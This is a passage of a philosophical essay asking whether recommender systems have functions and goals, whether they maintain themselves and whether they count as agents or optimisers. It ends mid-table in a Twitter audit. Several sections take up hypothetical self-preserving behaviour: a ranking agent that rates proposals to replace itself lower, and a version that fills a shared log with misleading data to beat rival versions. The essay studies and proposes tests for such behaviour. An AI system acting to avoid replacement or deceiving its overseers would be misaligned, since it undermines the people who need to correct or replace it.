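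Wright's definition counts too many effects as functions. In a counterexample from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, gas escapes from a leaking hose and knocks out the scientist who was about to mend it. The leak continues because it releases gas, so on Wright's definition releasing gas is the leak's function, which seems wrong. A recommender system could have a similar fault, such as a bug that stops the system from logging the errors that would reveal the bug.

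Ruth Millikan's account, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), avoids this by requiring a history of copying. Roughly, a thing has the function of producing an effect if it is a copy of earlier things that produced that effect, and it exists partly because they did. Nobody copied the leak from earlier leaks that had knocked people out. Engineers do copy code from one version of a recommender system to the next, so its traits can have functions in Millikan's sense. She also allows a thing to get a function from its maker's purposes, which covers newly designed parts.

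A trait's history can therefore matter more than its present effect in determining its function. The sleep reminders on the Chinese video platform increased late-night viewing, but the platform introduced them to reduce it, so keeping people up was not their function. If the platform had noticed the increase and kept the reminders for that reason, keeping people up would have become the function of later copies.

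Good evidence for such a function is easier to get in software than in biology. A biologist usually has to infer why a trait spread among past generations of animals, while a company can test a version that differs from the current one in a single trait, record the result and note why it launched the winner. But useless code also gets copied when it is part of a version that won for other reasons, so a trait's long survival alone does not show that it has a function.

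### Does it maintain itself as an organism does?

Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman (2021), in *The social turn of artificial intelligence*, treat a recommender system and its users as a single machine with people among its parts. They note that the system needs to perform well to keep attracting participants, and so "approaches the condition of an autopoietic process".

In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela (1980) used the concept of autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making", to define life. An autopoietic machine is a network of processes that produces its own components. Those components must keep regenerating the network that produced them and mark it off as a distinct unit in the space where it exists. In a living cell, chemical reactions make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that the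 reactions need.

Maturana and Varela contrast this with a car. A car has many processes that depend on each other, but none of them makes pistons or tyres. They call such machines allopoietic, meaning that the machines produce something other than themselves.

| Part of a recommender system | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Training data | Users' responses to recommendations |
| The numbers inside the model | Training on that data |
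| Videos | Creators, partly in response to exposure |
| Users | The outside world, though recommendations help to keep them |
| Code and repairs | Engineers, and increasingly AI agents |
| Servers and electricity | Suppliers, whom the company pays |

Recommendations and users' responses form a real loop of production, unlike anything in a car, because the responses train the model that makes the next recommendations. If creators count as part of the system, the loop also includes videos. But it attracts users without producing them, and it depends on outsiders to write its code, supply its power, and repair or replace its servers.

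The boundary is also a problem, because a cell's own processes make its membrane, whereas a company decides which accounts, countries and products its recommender system covers. Maturana and Varela also require an autopoietic machine to subordinate all its changes to maintaining its own organisation. YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time doesn't meet this requirement, because the company switched to get something different from the system.

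One way to improve the fit is to redraw the system so that its components are events instead of people and machines, much as the sociologist Niklas Luhmann treated social systems as made of communications. Each recommendation then helps produce a response, which helps produce later recommendations. This version is the most favourable to Cristianini and colleagues' remark, but it works by excluding everything the system can't produce.

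The other option is to include the whole company. Viewing brings in advertising revenue, which pays for engineers, servers and electricity. The management theorist Stafford Beer argued in his preface to Maturana and Varela's book that every cohesive social institution, including a firm, is autopoietic because it survives even when its appearance and apparent purpose change completely. Maturana and Varela did not settle the question. If Beer was right, the company maintains itself, and the recommender system is a replaceable part of it. Maturana and Varela allow such parts not to be autopoietic.

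When AI agents write code for a recommender system, the system partly produces one more of the things it needs. Kuaishou's agents change the recommender system and revise their own instructions based on past experiments. But such systems are still some way from making what they need, because guardrails and human reviewers can stop a change, and YouTube's agents run on Gemini models that Google built for general use.

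Even a perfect fit wouldn't mean that the system wants to survive. Maturana and Varela hold that purposes belong to an observer's description of a machine and not to its organisation, and they call living things "purposeless systems". Cristianini and colleagues regard recommender systems as driven by goals, but describe the goal as "externally set", perhaps to increase traffic and advertising revenue. A machine that works to produce revenue for its owner is allopoietic by Maturana and Varela's definition.

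A stronger case for self-maintenance would need evidence of repair. If a fifth of a platform's users left overnight, and the recommender system changed its behaviour in ways that brought the number back up without engineers altering anything, it would be compensating for a disturbance somewhat as an organism does. A system trained on retention might do this a little by learning from the users who remain. But it learns nothing from people who never open the app, and the marketing department is usually responsible for winning them back.

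### Acting to avoid replacement

The last and strongest reading requires a model to behave differently because its behaviour affects whether engineers replace it. No published evidence appears to support this reading for any deployed recommender system.

To adapt to keep itself in use, a recommender system would need some information about whether it is likely to stay in use and some way to influence that outcome. YouTube's ranking model can influence the outcome, because its rankings affect the metrics used to decide whether to keep it. But it lacks the information, since its inputs describe users and videos, and a separate agent ends the experiments.

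A platform could test whether a recommender adapts to keep itself in use by giving its ranking model an extra input that signals when the next week's results will decide whether engineers replace it. The signal would be accurate for one random group of users and meaningless for another. If the model learned to favor recommendations that bring quick visits in the decisive weeks, even though this somewhat reduced the reward it was trained on, and did so only where the signal was accurate, that would be evidence that it adapts to stay in use. Better results in those weeks wouldn't be enough by themselves, since a model trained for engagement is optimized for good results every week.

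Selection could also produce something that looks like self-defence. Suppose one version happens to fill the shared log with misleading data and corrects for it in its own training, but its rivals don't. That version would beat its rivals in tests, and engineers would keep it and copy its code. Krueger and colleagues showed with population-based training that copying the winners can bring out behaviour that the reward itself doesn't favour. The misleading data would then have the function of defeating rivals, but the version would go on producing it even when it had none. To distinguish this from a defence that responds to a threat, an experimenter could remove the rivals and see whether the behaviour stopped.

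The agents that develop recommender systems are better placed to act to keep themselves in use than the models that rank videos. YouTube's online agent reads the history of past experiments and decides which tests to end, so it has information and influence over which ranking models stay in use, but not over whether it does. Engineers could give such an agent two equally well-supported proposals, one to replace a ranking model and the other to replace the agent itself. If it consistently rated the second lower, but stopped doing so when the proposal was to replace a different agent, that would support the view that it acts to keep itself in use.

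## Is a recommender system an agent?

Whether a recommender system is an agent depends on the definition of agency and on what counts as part of the system. The narrowest definition of the system includes only the ranking model between updates, while its parameters are fixed. A broader one adds the process that retrains the model on new data. The broadest includes the whole platform, with its users, creators and engineers.

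The traditional philosophical account, developed by Donald Davidson, treats action as behaviour caused in the right way by beliefs and desires. *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Longin, 2020) argues that AI systems don't meet this standard because any meaning their internal states have comes from their developers. Most recent accounts of artificial agency have weaker requirements. They don't require consciousness, and some count a single cell as an agent.

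### Social machines

Cristianini and colleagues call a recommender together with its users a social machine. Software connects the people in it and limits what each of them can do. The argument that such a machine can be an agent rests on three definitions:

- An agent is a system that can choose among several actions, where at least one variable in its environment depends on the choice.
- An agent is autonomous if its own internal states and processes determine its choices, in a way that depends on its current and past interactions with the environment.
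- An autonomous agent is teleological, or goal-driven, if one can model its behaviour as choosing actions for their expected utility. It doesn't have to find the best action, but on average it must do better than random at achieving some outcome, which then counts as its goal.

An agent can be autonomous even if something else set its goal. For example, American eels all migrate to the Sargasso Sea, but each eel chooses its movements to suit its own situation. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online for pay, is usually not autonomous, because customers outside the system specify the tasks.

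The machine's goal can also differ from the goals of the people in it. In the ESP game, played online, two strangers look at the same picture and score if they type the same label. They can't communicate, so each does best by typing the most obvious word. The players want points, but the game produces accurate labels. Similarly, people go to YouTube to find something to watch, and their choices give the system the information it needs to keep them watching.

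All three candidates are agents by these definitions. Even a ranking model between updates affects what appears on the screen, bases its choices on the user's history and does better than random at getting engagement. Cristianini and colleagues focus on the larger system because they attribute its intelligence to the interaction between software and users.

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, had drawn the boundary more tightly. There the software alone is the agent, and the user is part of its environment. The expected utility of an action a in state s_i is

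EU(a, s_i) = Σ_j P(s_j | a, s_i) × U(a, s_j)

where P is the chance that the action leads to state s_j and U is the value of that result to the software. Suppose the software values minutes watched. A documentary has a 30% chance of a 20-minute view, worth 6 minutes on average, and a comedy clip has an 80% chance of a 5-minute view, worth 4. The software recommends the documentary, whatever the user had hoped to do with the evening.

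Where we draw the agent's boundary affects how we describe manipulation. If the agent includes users as well as software, changing a user's tastes is an adjustment to one of its own parts. Counting only the software as the agent makes the user someone outside it, so it is easier to say who has wronged whom.

The test of doing better than random is also too broad. Suppose a bug makes a feed show people the video they most recently skipped. Its choices depend on past interactions, and it does better than chance at showing people videos they dislike, so by the definitions above it is an autonomous agent with that goal. Cristianini and colleagues may accept this, since they adopt Stafford Beer's slogan that "the purpose of a system is what it does". But then a working recommender has many goals. It does better than chance at raising watch time, and also at showing videos with lurid thumbnails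 if those get clicks. To tell whether showing lurid thumbnails is a goal or a side effect, one would need to know whether the system would drop them if they stopped getting clicks.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe, so it isn't an agent.

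Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so 25% of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will switch. A clockwork mouse that always runs right does equally well at first but never switches.

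Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into a two-part experiment. The experimenter first changes how the consequences of a decision work, gives the system a chance to learn about the change, and checks whether its decision rule changes too. The experimenter then cuts the decision off from its consequences and repeats the test, and this time the rule should stay the same. If the mouse ends up in a random square whatever it chooses, the position of the cheese gives it no reason to change its choice.

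A thermostat fails the experiment because it would still switch the heater on whenever the room got cold, even if the heater started to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if heaters cooled rooms, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues generally count a reinforcement learning system as an agent while it is being trained, but not the fixed policy that training produces.

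A ranking model would therefore not be an agent between updates. If long videos started making people close the app tomorrow, the model would keep ranking them by the same rule until the company retrained it. However, ranking models take a user's recent responses as input, so someone who skips three long videos may get shorter ones. Depending on the timescale, this could be a fixed rule responding to new information or a rule that has changed. In the mouse example, the rule can change between episodes but not during one, so the feed has adapted if an episode is a single request but not if it is a whole evening.

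The model with its retraining process seems to pass the first part of the experiment, because retraining would teach it to rank long videos lower. The second part is a problem for supervised learning. Suppose the app ignores the ranking and shows everyone random videos, while the company keeps logging responses and retraining the model. If tastes shift from cookery to football, the retrained model will rank football higher, even though its ranking no longer affects what people see. The change reflects people's tastes rather than the effects of the model's choices. A system that learned only from the rewards that followed its choices would get no signal to change, because every choice would do equally well.

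That result depends on treating the ranking and the video shown as separate variables. If the diagram contains only the ranking and the engagement that follows, cutting the link between them means that engagement is the same whatever the ranking, perhaps because people like all videos equally. The supervised model then has nothing to learn from, so its ranking doesn't change and it passes the test for agency. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts depend on which variables someone includes, and in this case one extra variable determines whether the most common kind of recommender is an agent.

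Kenton and colleagues also apply their method to a proposal for making recommenders safer. The proposal was to reward a system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks, so that changing the user's opinions would not increase its reward. They point out that companies usually build such user models from past clicks. If certain articles led people to adopt more extreme views, their clicks would change, and so would the user model and the recommendations. The system would then still be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

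The platform passes both parts of the test, because engineers respond to what their systems do. For example, Facebook's engineers would have had no reason to cut the weight on reshares if the weight had no effect on anyone's feed. But this may show only that the engineers are agents. The method groups decisions by the outcome they serve, so engineers who pursue revenue and creators who pursue exposure would appear as separate agents, though a coarser diagram could still show a single agent. Kenton and colleagues accept either one agent or two as a description of a standard training method in which one component chooses actions and another scores them.

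### Goals from reinforcement learning

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that whether a system is an agent depends on how it came to behave as it does. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory that agents learn to produce behaviour in response to internal states that indicate something about the world, as when a bird learns to peck at red pellets. Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image-labelling program, also fits this description. It learned to output "panda" when its internal state indicated a panda, but it doesn't pursue anything.

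He therefore adds that an agent's responses must come from a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. The process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function must be to increase some kind of feedback over a whole series of interactions.

Q-learning shows how this works. After each action, it adjusts its estimate of the action's value in proportion to

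R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, γ is the discount factor and Q(s, a) is the old estimate. Suppose a recommendation with an estimated value of 0.6 earns no immediate reward but leads to a situation where the best action has an estimated value of 0.9. If γ is 0.95, the result is 0 + 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.255, so the recommendation's estimated value rises. Over many rounds, actions that made later rewards possible receive credit for them.

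Butlin concludes that supervised learning gives the parts of a system functions but doesn't give the system goals, because it doesn't take into account what happens after each output. Having a function isn't enough to make something an agent, since a heart has a function and isn't one.

By this standard, Kuaishou's RLUR, which learned to shorten the gaps between users' visits, is an agent. A ranking model trained only to predict likes and replies isn't an agent, however often the company retrains it. Most systems for "bandit" problems aren't agents either, because they learn which of several options gives the highest reward in a situation that their choices don't change.

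Butlin disagrees with Kenton's team about whether a system is still an agent after training stops. Butlin thinks an RLUR policy with fixed parameters is still an agent, because its choices result from learning that was sensitive to their later effects. This reasoning would have an awkward consequence if Kuaishou used supervised learning to train a second model to copy RLUR's choices. The copy would show people the same videos, but Butlin would deny that it had goals, because its learning was never sensitive to later effects.

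Real recommenders also mix reinforcement learning with supervised learning. RLUR's policy only sets eight weights, which multiply the predictions of supervised models. Perhaps the agent is the whole combination, since it selects the videos.

The question is harder when companies choose between supervised models by testing them. Suppose a company runs twenty versions of an ordinary ranking model for a month, keeps the one with the most total viewing, makes twenty variations on it and repeats. A version that loses a few clicks today but brings people back tomorrow can win, even though nobody trained any of the models to bring people back. Population-based training led to cooperation in Krueger and colleagues' game in the same way.

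Butlin accepts a method called Monte Carlo control as sufficient for agency. The method records the total reward that followed each choice and favours choices with high totals, without tracking which situations they led to. The company does much the same when it tests whole versions of the model. Butlin could reply that the learning itself must be sensitive to later effects, and that here only the selection between versions is. But agency would then depend on which step of the search is sensitive to those effects, and learning and selection are harder to separate at YouTube, where AI agents now run much of the selection.

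### Degrees of agency

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* replaces the yes-or-no question with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. To be an agent at all, a system must be at least minimally goal-directed, meaning that it aims to reach certain states in many different situations and to maintain them when something disturbs them. "Aims" here means that describing the system as having the goal helps people predict, understand or control it, and doesn't imply an inner life. A chess program meets this minimum requirement, but a pocket calculator doesn't.

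Most recommenders probably qualify as agents too, since it is useful to think of a feed as aiming for engagement. But the goal we attribute to them has to be specific. Someone who thought an ordinary ranking model was aiming to bring the user back tomorrow would expect it to give up a click today, and would usually be wrong.

A higher degree of agency requires what psychologists call goal-directed control, as opposed to habitual control. A system with goal-directed control separately represents how valuable each outcome is and how likely each action is to produce it, then combines the two to calculate which action has the highest expected value. A system under habitual control learns the values of actions directly. Researchers can tell the two apart in animals by making a food reward unpleasant. An animal under goal-directed control soon stops working for the food, while one under habitual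 control carries on for a while.

By this distinction, the ordinary ranking model seems closer to goal-directed control than RLUR, even though only RLUR has goals by Butlin's account. X's ranking score keeps the predicted chance of each response separate from the weight on it, so if engineers lower the weight on likes, the ranking changes at the next request, without retraining. RLUR's critic, by contrast, learned the long-term value of the policy's choices directly. If Kuaishou stopped caring about return visits, the policy would keep optimising for them until the company retrained it.

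One could object that the weights belong to X's engineers. The ranking model also scores nothing for planning, which Dung, following Butlin, takes to require learned sensitivity to instrumental value. Butlin argues in a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), that reinforcement learning systems that search ahead with a model of their environment may even act for reasons. Dung replies that this ability is only goal-directed control. Intentionality, in Dung's sense, involves having beliefs and typically being able to reflect on one's reasons, and no recommender described so far does anything like that.

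On autonomy, Dung notes that ChatGPT starts acting only when someone prompts it. A feed likewise ranks videos only when the app requests them, though a system that decides when to send notifications is a little more autonomous.

The efficacy dimension fits recommenders badly because it measures how directly a system acts, which is a poor guide to how much difference the system makes. Dung gives a system no efficacy if it only presents information to a person, who then acts on it. A recommender that selects what a billion people see would therefore score near zero, below a program that controls a character in a video game.

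The platform scores well on every dimension if its staff's abilities count as its own. Its managers plan years ahead and can explain their reasons. Its software may contribute very little to that score.

### Norms of its own

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde start from living things. They require an agent to be an individual distinct from its surroundings, to actively regulate its exchanges with those surroundings, and to do so according to norms. For example, a bacterium swimming towards sugar has a membrane that separates it from the water, spends energy to move, and can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from its own need to stay alive. An agent also helps to sustain itself by regulating its exchanges. It doesn't have to be alive, but it must be organised in this way.

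Neither a ranking model nor its retraining process seems to be an agent. Engineers at Kuaishou decided that shorter gaps between visits were better, and retraining changes the model's parameters but not that standard. The company also decides what counts as part of the system.

Longin disagrees, and argues that all AI systems meet the three conditions because their hardware or software distinguishes them from their surroundings, they use computing resources to act, and they pursue the goals that people program into them. But Longin summarizes the third condition as requiring the system itself to generate its norms, and a programmed goal doesn't obviously meet that condition. If it did, nearly any program would be an agent, and Longin criticizes broad definitions like this one for that reason.

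The platform is a better candidate. Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that this approach can establish agency in systems that contain people but aren't people themselves, while accounts based on intention can't. A platform's managers choose its goals, and its revenue keeps it running. But its boundaries are unclear. Someone who posts the same video on YouTube and TikTok would be part of two agents at once, and many users have never heard of the goals they would supposedly share. The company alone is a clearer individual, but then users and creators are part of its environment.

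These conditions also exclude systems that are very good at achieving their designers' goals. For example, a chess program that beats every human opponent has no norms of its own in this sense. If we ask about agency to find out what a system might do to people, how well it achieves its objective may matter more than where its norms come from.

### Does agency help to explain harm?

In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook argues that recommenders are risky because of their unusual mixture of agent-like features. Crook's example is a video recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise watch time. Crook rates it high on goal-directedness and on how well its parts work together, and fairly high on learning and flexibility. It rates low on autonomy and on coordinating its actions over time, and very low on having a body and reflecting on its goals.

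People recognise agents largely by features that this recommender lacks, such as a body and self-propelled movement. A runner who meets a growling dog slows down or takes another path. A feed gives no such warning, yet it can learn about a person and pursue its objective effectively. Crook argues that people are therefore less careful with it than they should be. Four conditions would have to hold for this to explain a harm:

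1. The person suffers the harm by acting against their higher-order goals, such as goals for their health or career, while using the system.
2. The system behaves as if it were maximising a measure that depends on the person acting against those goals.
3. The harm would have been less severe if the system had lacked its agent-like abilities.
4. The harm would have been less severe if the person had recognised the system as an agent.

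Crook applies the conditions to digital addiction. Many people say they spend more time on these services than they would like, which supports the first condition. The second is less well supported, because a system that maximises watch time gets the same reward whether a person regrets two hours of viewing or is glad of them. The system works against the person only to the extent that extra viewing comes at the expense of their other goals.

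For the third condition, Crook cites a 2018 study by Hasan and colleagues, which linked the use of recommender systems to excessive use of video websites. But heavy viewers see more recommendations, so heavy viewing may partly explain the link. If accurate recommendations do cause overuse, their accuracy alone may explain it. The recommender system in Crook's example also learns strategies for keeping people engaged over time, which an ordinary ranking model doesn't do, so its profile may not apply to most feeds.

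Crook's argument depends on the fourth condition, because without it the system's abilities would be enough for the explanation. The evidence for this condition comes from studies in which people responded differently to automated systems depending on how researchers described them. Crook calls this "merely suggestive evidence" and wants further experiments.

A platform could test Crook's account by leaving the ranking alone and changing only a notice at the top of the feed. A random third of users would read that the feed is an agent trying to keep them watching. Another third would read that people often stay longer than they intend, and the rest would see no notice. If both notices reduced regretted viewing equally, calling the feed an agent would have no added benefit. If the notice about an agent worked better, that would support Crook's account.

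### Agency as accountability

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that people attribute agency to one another, and to machines, in particular social situations. On this view, a system doesn't have agency in the way that it has a size or a speed, and the same chatbot can be an agent to one user and not to another. They therefore think it makes no sense to score an AI system's agency or to call a new model "more agentic".

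Their alternative combines flexibility with accountability. Flexibility means being able to control one's behaviour, design it for a purpose and anticipate how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the behaviour, recognise a right to it or hold someone to a duty, and ask for the reasons behind it. All six 1990s definitions of software agents that they examined included control over behaviour, but only one included any kind of accountability.

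On one view, an agent must be something people can hold to account, so the company is the agent and its ranking model isn't. People do talk about "the algorithm" as if it were to blame for what they see. But when European political parties objected to the effects of Facebook's 2018 ranking formula, they complained to Facebook, and nobody expected the model to give its reasons or make amends.

Timaite and Castelle warn that talk of AI agents could let companies avoid liability for what their products do, which they call "agency washing". This is a problem for Crook's suggestion that the law could require companies to tell users when they are dealing with a partly agent-like system. A notice that the feed has its own goals might make users more careful, but it might also make them less likely to blame the company. A notice that the company designed the feed to keep users watching would avoid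 this.

Still, agency can't be only a matter of attribution. If a country stopped holding anyone accountable for recommendations, RLUR would keep learning to shorten the gaps between visits, and the experiments that Kenton and colleagues describe would have the same results. Something about the system doesn't depend on the social situation, whether or not one calls it agency. Attributing agency to a system also doesn't have to excuse its owner. Most people would call a dog an agent, and its owner may still have to pay if it bites someone.

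The two positions overlap more than they seem to, because Crook's fourth condition is about whether people attribute agency to a feed. Crook's explanation of digital addiction therefore doesn't require agency to be a property of the feed alone.

### Facts or words?

The table applies each account to the three candidates. Several verdicts are inferences from the definitions.

| Account | Ranking model between updates | Model with its retraining process | Whole platform |
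|---|---|---|---|
| Cristianini and colleagues | Yes, because it beats chance at winning engagement | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, because people and software together steer towards a goal |
| Kenton and colleagues | No, because its rule is fixed, unless responding to a user's recent behaviour counts as a change of rule | Yes with reinforcement learning; with supervised learning, it depends on the variables | Yes, but perhaps as several agents |
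| Butlin | Only if it came from reinforcement learning | Only if it uses reinforcement learning | Unclear, because staff learn from long-term results but the account focuses on single learning systems |
| Dung | Yes, to a low degree | Yes, to a slightly higher degree, because it keeps learning | Yes, to a high degree if the abilities of staff count |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | No, because its norms come from engineers | No, for the same reason | Possibly, but its boundary is unclear |
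| Timaite and Castelle | No, because nobody can hold it to account | No, for the same reason | The company is, because people can hold it to account |

The accounts come closest to agreeing about the platform, but we learn little about recommender systems from that, because any organisation with thousands of employees contains agents, whatever its software does. A more informative result is that an ordinary supervised model between updates is an agent only on the two most permissive accounts, those of Cristianini's team and Dung.

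Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "agent" means. Butlin and Kenton's team could agree on every number in RLUR and every step of its training and still disagree about whether it is an agent between updates, because Butlin cares about the process that shaped its choices and Kenton's team cares about whether it would adapt now. No experiment could settle that, but the disagreement over this case would disappear if they replaced "agent" with the more specific terms "shaped by long-term reward" and "still adapting".

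Some disagreements would remain even if people stopped using the word "agent", because they concern facts that nobody has established. One is how far a fixed ranking model adjusts, within an evening, when its recommendations start to have different effects. A platform could test this by making the app pause briefly after every long video for a random group of users, without retraining the model on their responses, and checking whether their feeds moved towards shorter videos. It is also unknown whether tests that run for months favour supervised models that get fewer clicks now but more visits later, a trade-off that reinforcement learning can make, and whether people use a feed more carefully when they think of it as an agent. The answers would matter to people who design or regulate feeds.

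## What follows from calling a recommender system an optimiser?

People who call a recommender system an optimiser often go on to talk about what it wants and what it might do to get it. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Companies optimise recommender systems for engagement.
2. Anything optimised for a result pursues that result.
3. Anything that pursues a result is an agent with that result as its goal.
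4. An agent with a goal will protect its own operation, because it can't reach the goal once someone has switched it off.

The first step is roughly true, though it leaves open which part of the system optimises. Each later step can fail even if the one before it holds.

### What optimises and what gets optimised

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) divides optimisation into two loose kinds. A selection process tries many options, gets a score for each and keeps the best, so only its final output matters. A control process acts in the world and gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't fly ten routes and then choose the best. The two kinds often occur together. A chess program plays each game only once, but it picks each move by searching through many possible ones.

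A recommender system also combines them.

| Process | What it chooses | What it is scored on | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The numbers inside the ranking model | Accuracy in predicting recorded responses | Selection |
| Sorting at each request | Videos from the list of candidates | The ranking score | Selection |
| Serving a user for an evening | One sequence of videos, with no second try | Minutes watched, or whatever else an observer cares about | Control |
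| Launch decisions | A version of the system | The company's metrics in live tests | Selection, but each test also affects real users |

In an ordinary supervised-learning system, only the launch decisions use measured engagement as the score. The ranking model is mainly something that other processes optimise. Demski was responding to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which calls a system an optimiser only if it searches internally for options that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, although its makers optimised it to keep water in. A neural network that predicts the chance that a user will like an item doesn't obviously qualify either, since that task doesn't require it to search.

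The sorting step fits the definition, since it searches through the candidate posts and the weights represent its objective. But it searches only among existing posts, not for ways to change a user's tastes, influence a creator or defeat a rival version. Calling the whole system an optimiser is therefore correct, but it doesn't help us much to predict what the system would do to raise engagement.

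### Warblers, thermostats and the square root of two

A process can optimise something for a goal without making it pursue that goal. Natural selection has shaped reed warblers to leave descendants, yet a reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest. The bird responds to an open beak because doing so usually helped its ancestors' young. A ranking model likewise applies patterns that held in its training data, and keeps applying them after they stop bringing engagement, until the company retrains it.

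A thermostat, by contrast, steers a room towards 20 degrees without searching through any options, so one could say it pursues that temperature. But if someone turns the dial to 15, it steers towards 15 just as steadily, and it does nothing to stop anyone unplugging it.

Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) explains why the ability to correct disturbances doesn't imply self-protection. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. One example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting an estimate x to reduce

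(x² − 2)²

With a step size of 0.001, an estimate of 1 becomes 1.004, and after many more steps it settles at 1.414. If someone changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, it comes back down to 1.414. But if someone changes the 2 in the formula to a 3, the program settles at 1.732. The program corrects errors in its estimate but does not restore its original target.

A recommender system can adjust what it shows to meet its objective, but it relies on the company's engineers to keep that objective correct. When an Asian short-video platform withheld half of small creators' videos from some viewers, total viewing barely changed because the system found other videos to show. But if an engineer accidentally reversed the sign of the weight on likes, the system would rank posts lower if viewers were likely to like them. Nothing in the ranking model would correct the error, though the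 engineers would probably notice the fall in engagement and fix it.

Flint also denies that pursuing a result makes a system an agent. A tree that loses a branch keeps growing towards its full size, so Flint counts it as an optimising system, but not as a goal-directed agent. One also can't point to the part of the tree that does the optimising. Recommender systems are easier to separate into parts, since a company can replace the model, the weights or the launch rule individually and see what changes.

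*Defining optimization*, a description of research in agent foundations (the theory of what agents are and how they work), reports that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimising system. A definition alone would not settle whether a recommender would protect itself, because that also depends on facts about the system, such as whether the model has any information about its own replacement. The ranking models described earlier have no such information.

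### Is YouTube's algorithm already a manipulative AI?

Some people in online forums about AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) have argued that YouTube's recommender system is already a simple manipulative AI. They think it promotes addictive videos, including conspiracy theories, because earlier users who clicked on such videos tended to stay longer afterwards. They argue that supervised learning is enough to produce this behaviour. In one version, the resulting anger and radicalisation raise international tensions and so the risk of nuclear war.

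One reply is that training on past data doesn't reward a model for making its own predictions come true. Suppose the log contains 1,000 showings of a conspiracy video, and 100 viewers watched it to the end. On this log, a model that predicts a 10% chance of finishing has an average squared error of 0.09, while a model that predicts 30% has an error of 0.13. The higher prediction would make the feed show the video more often and perhaps win it more fans, but it can't change data that has already been recorded, so training favours the accurate model.

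The reply is right about a single round of training, but the original claim doesn't depend on self-fulfilling predictions. If conspiracy videos make people stay longer, a model that accurately predicts how long they will stay gives those videos a high score. The system then exploits the effect even though training never rewarded the model for causing it. Later rounds of training also use responses from people whom earlier recommendations have influenced, and launch tests score each version on live users. The reply also applies to less of YouTube than it once did, because the watch-page model now uses reinforcement learning.

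People who click on conspiracy videos may stay on YouTube longer because they have a free evening, not because of the videos. If so, showing the videos to others would add little viewing time. The predictions of a model trained only to predict viewing time don't distinguish this case from one where the videos cause people to stay.

The claim also conflates two things a system might learn. It could learn from one person's history that watching a polarising video is linked to that person's later viewing. To learn that a polarised country watches more YouTube, it would have to compare whole societies, and ordinary ranking models are not rewarded for effects on that scale. Recommendations could still polarise a country as a side effect, but calling this "manipulative" is fair only if the word includes influence that no person and no part of the software aims at.

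### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

Stafford Beer's slogan that "the purpose of a system is what it does" implies that if a feed makes people angry, that is its purpose, whatever its designers say. Beer sensibly wanted to stop people from inferring a system's purpose from its designers' good intentions, but his slogan also turns every side effect and failure into a purpose. For example, the Chinese platform's bedtime reminders kept people up, so the slogan implies that this was their purpose.

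Suppose three platforms show equally angry posts. Engineers at the first set out to promote anger. Engineers at the second put a high weight on replies, and angry posts happened to draw replies. The third shows posts newest first, and its users have chosen to follow angry people. According to the slogan, all three have the same purpose. But lowering the weight on replies would help only on the second, and posts on the third would change only if users followed different people or those people calmed down.

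In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Scott Alexander discusses the most popular defence of the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID). According to this defence, if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, it may be succeeding at another purpose that matters more to the people in charge. Alexander agrees that this is worth considering but objects that the slogan treats it as the only explanation.

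Decisions are better evidence of purpose than effects alone. When Facebook first pushed down "bad for the world" posts, people used it less, so it chose to push them down less strongly. That decision shows something about what its managers were willing to give up, but it doesn't show that the ranking model had a purpose.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

A recommender system does resemble an optimiser in an important way, because it can raise a measure at users' expense without anyone intending it. In the clickbait model, for example, engagement rises while the videos become worthless to viewers.

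Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one.

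| What participants judged | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether they wanted to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

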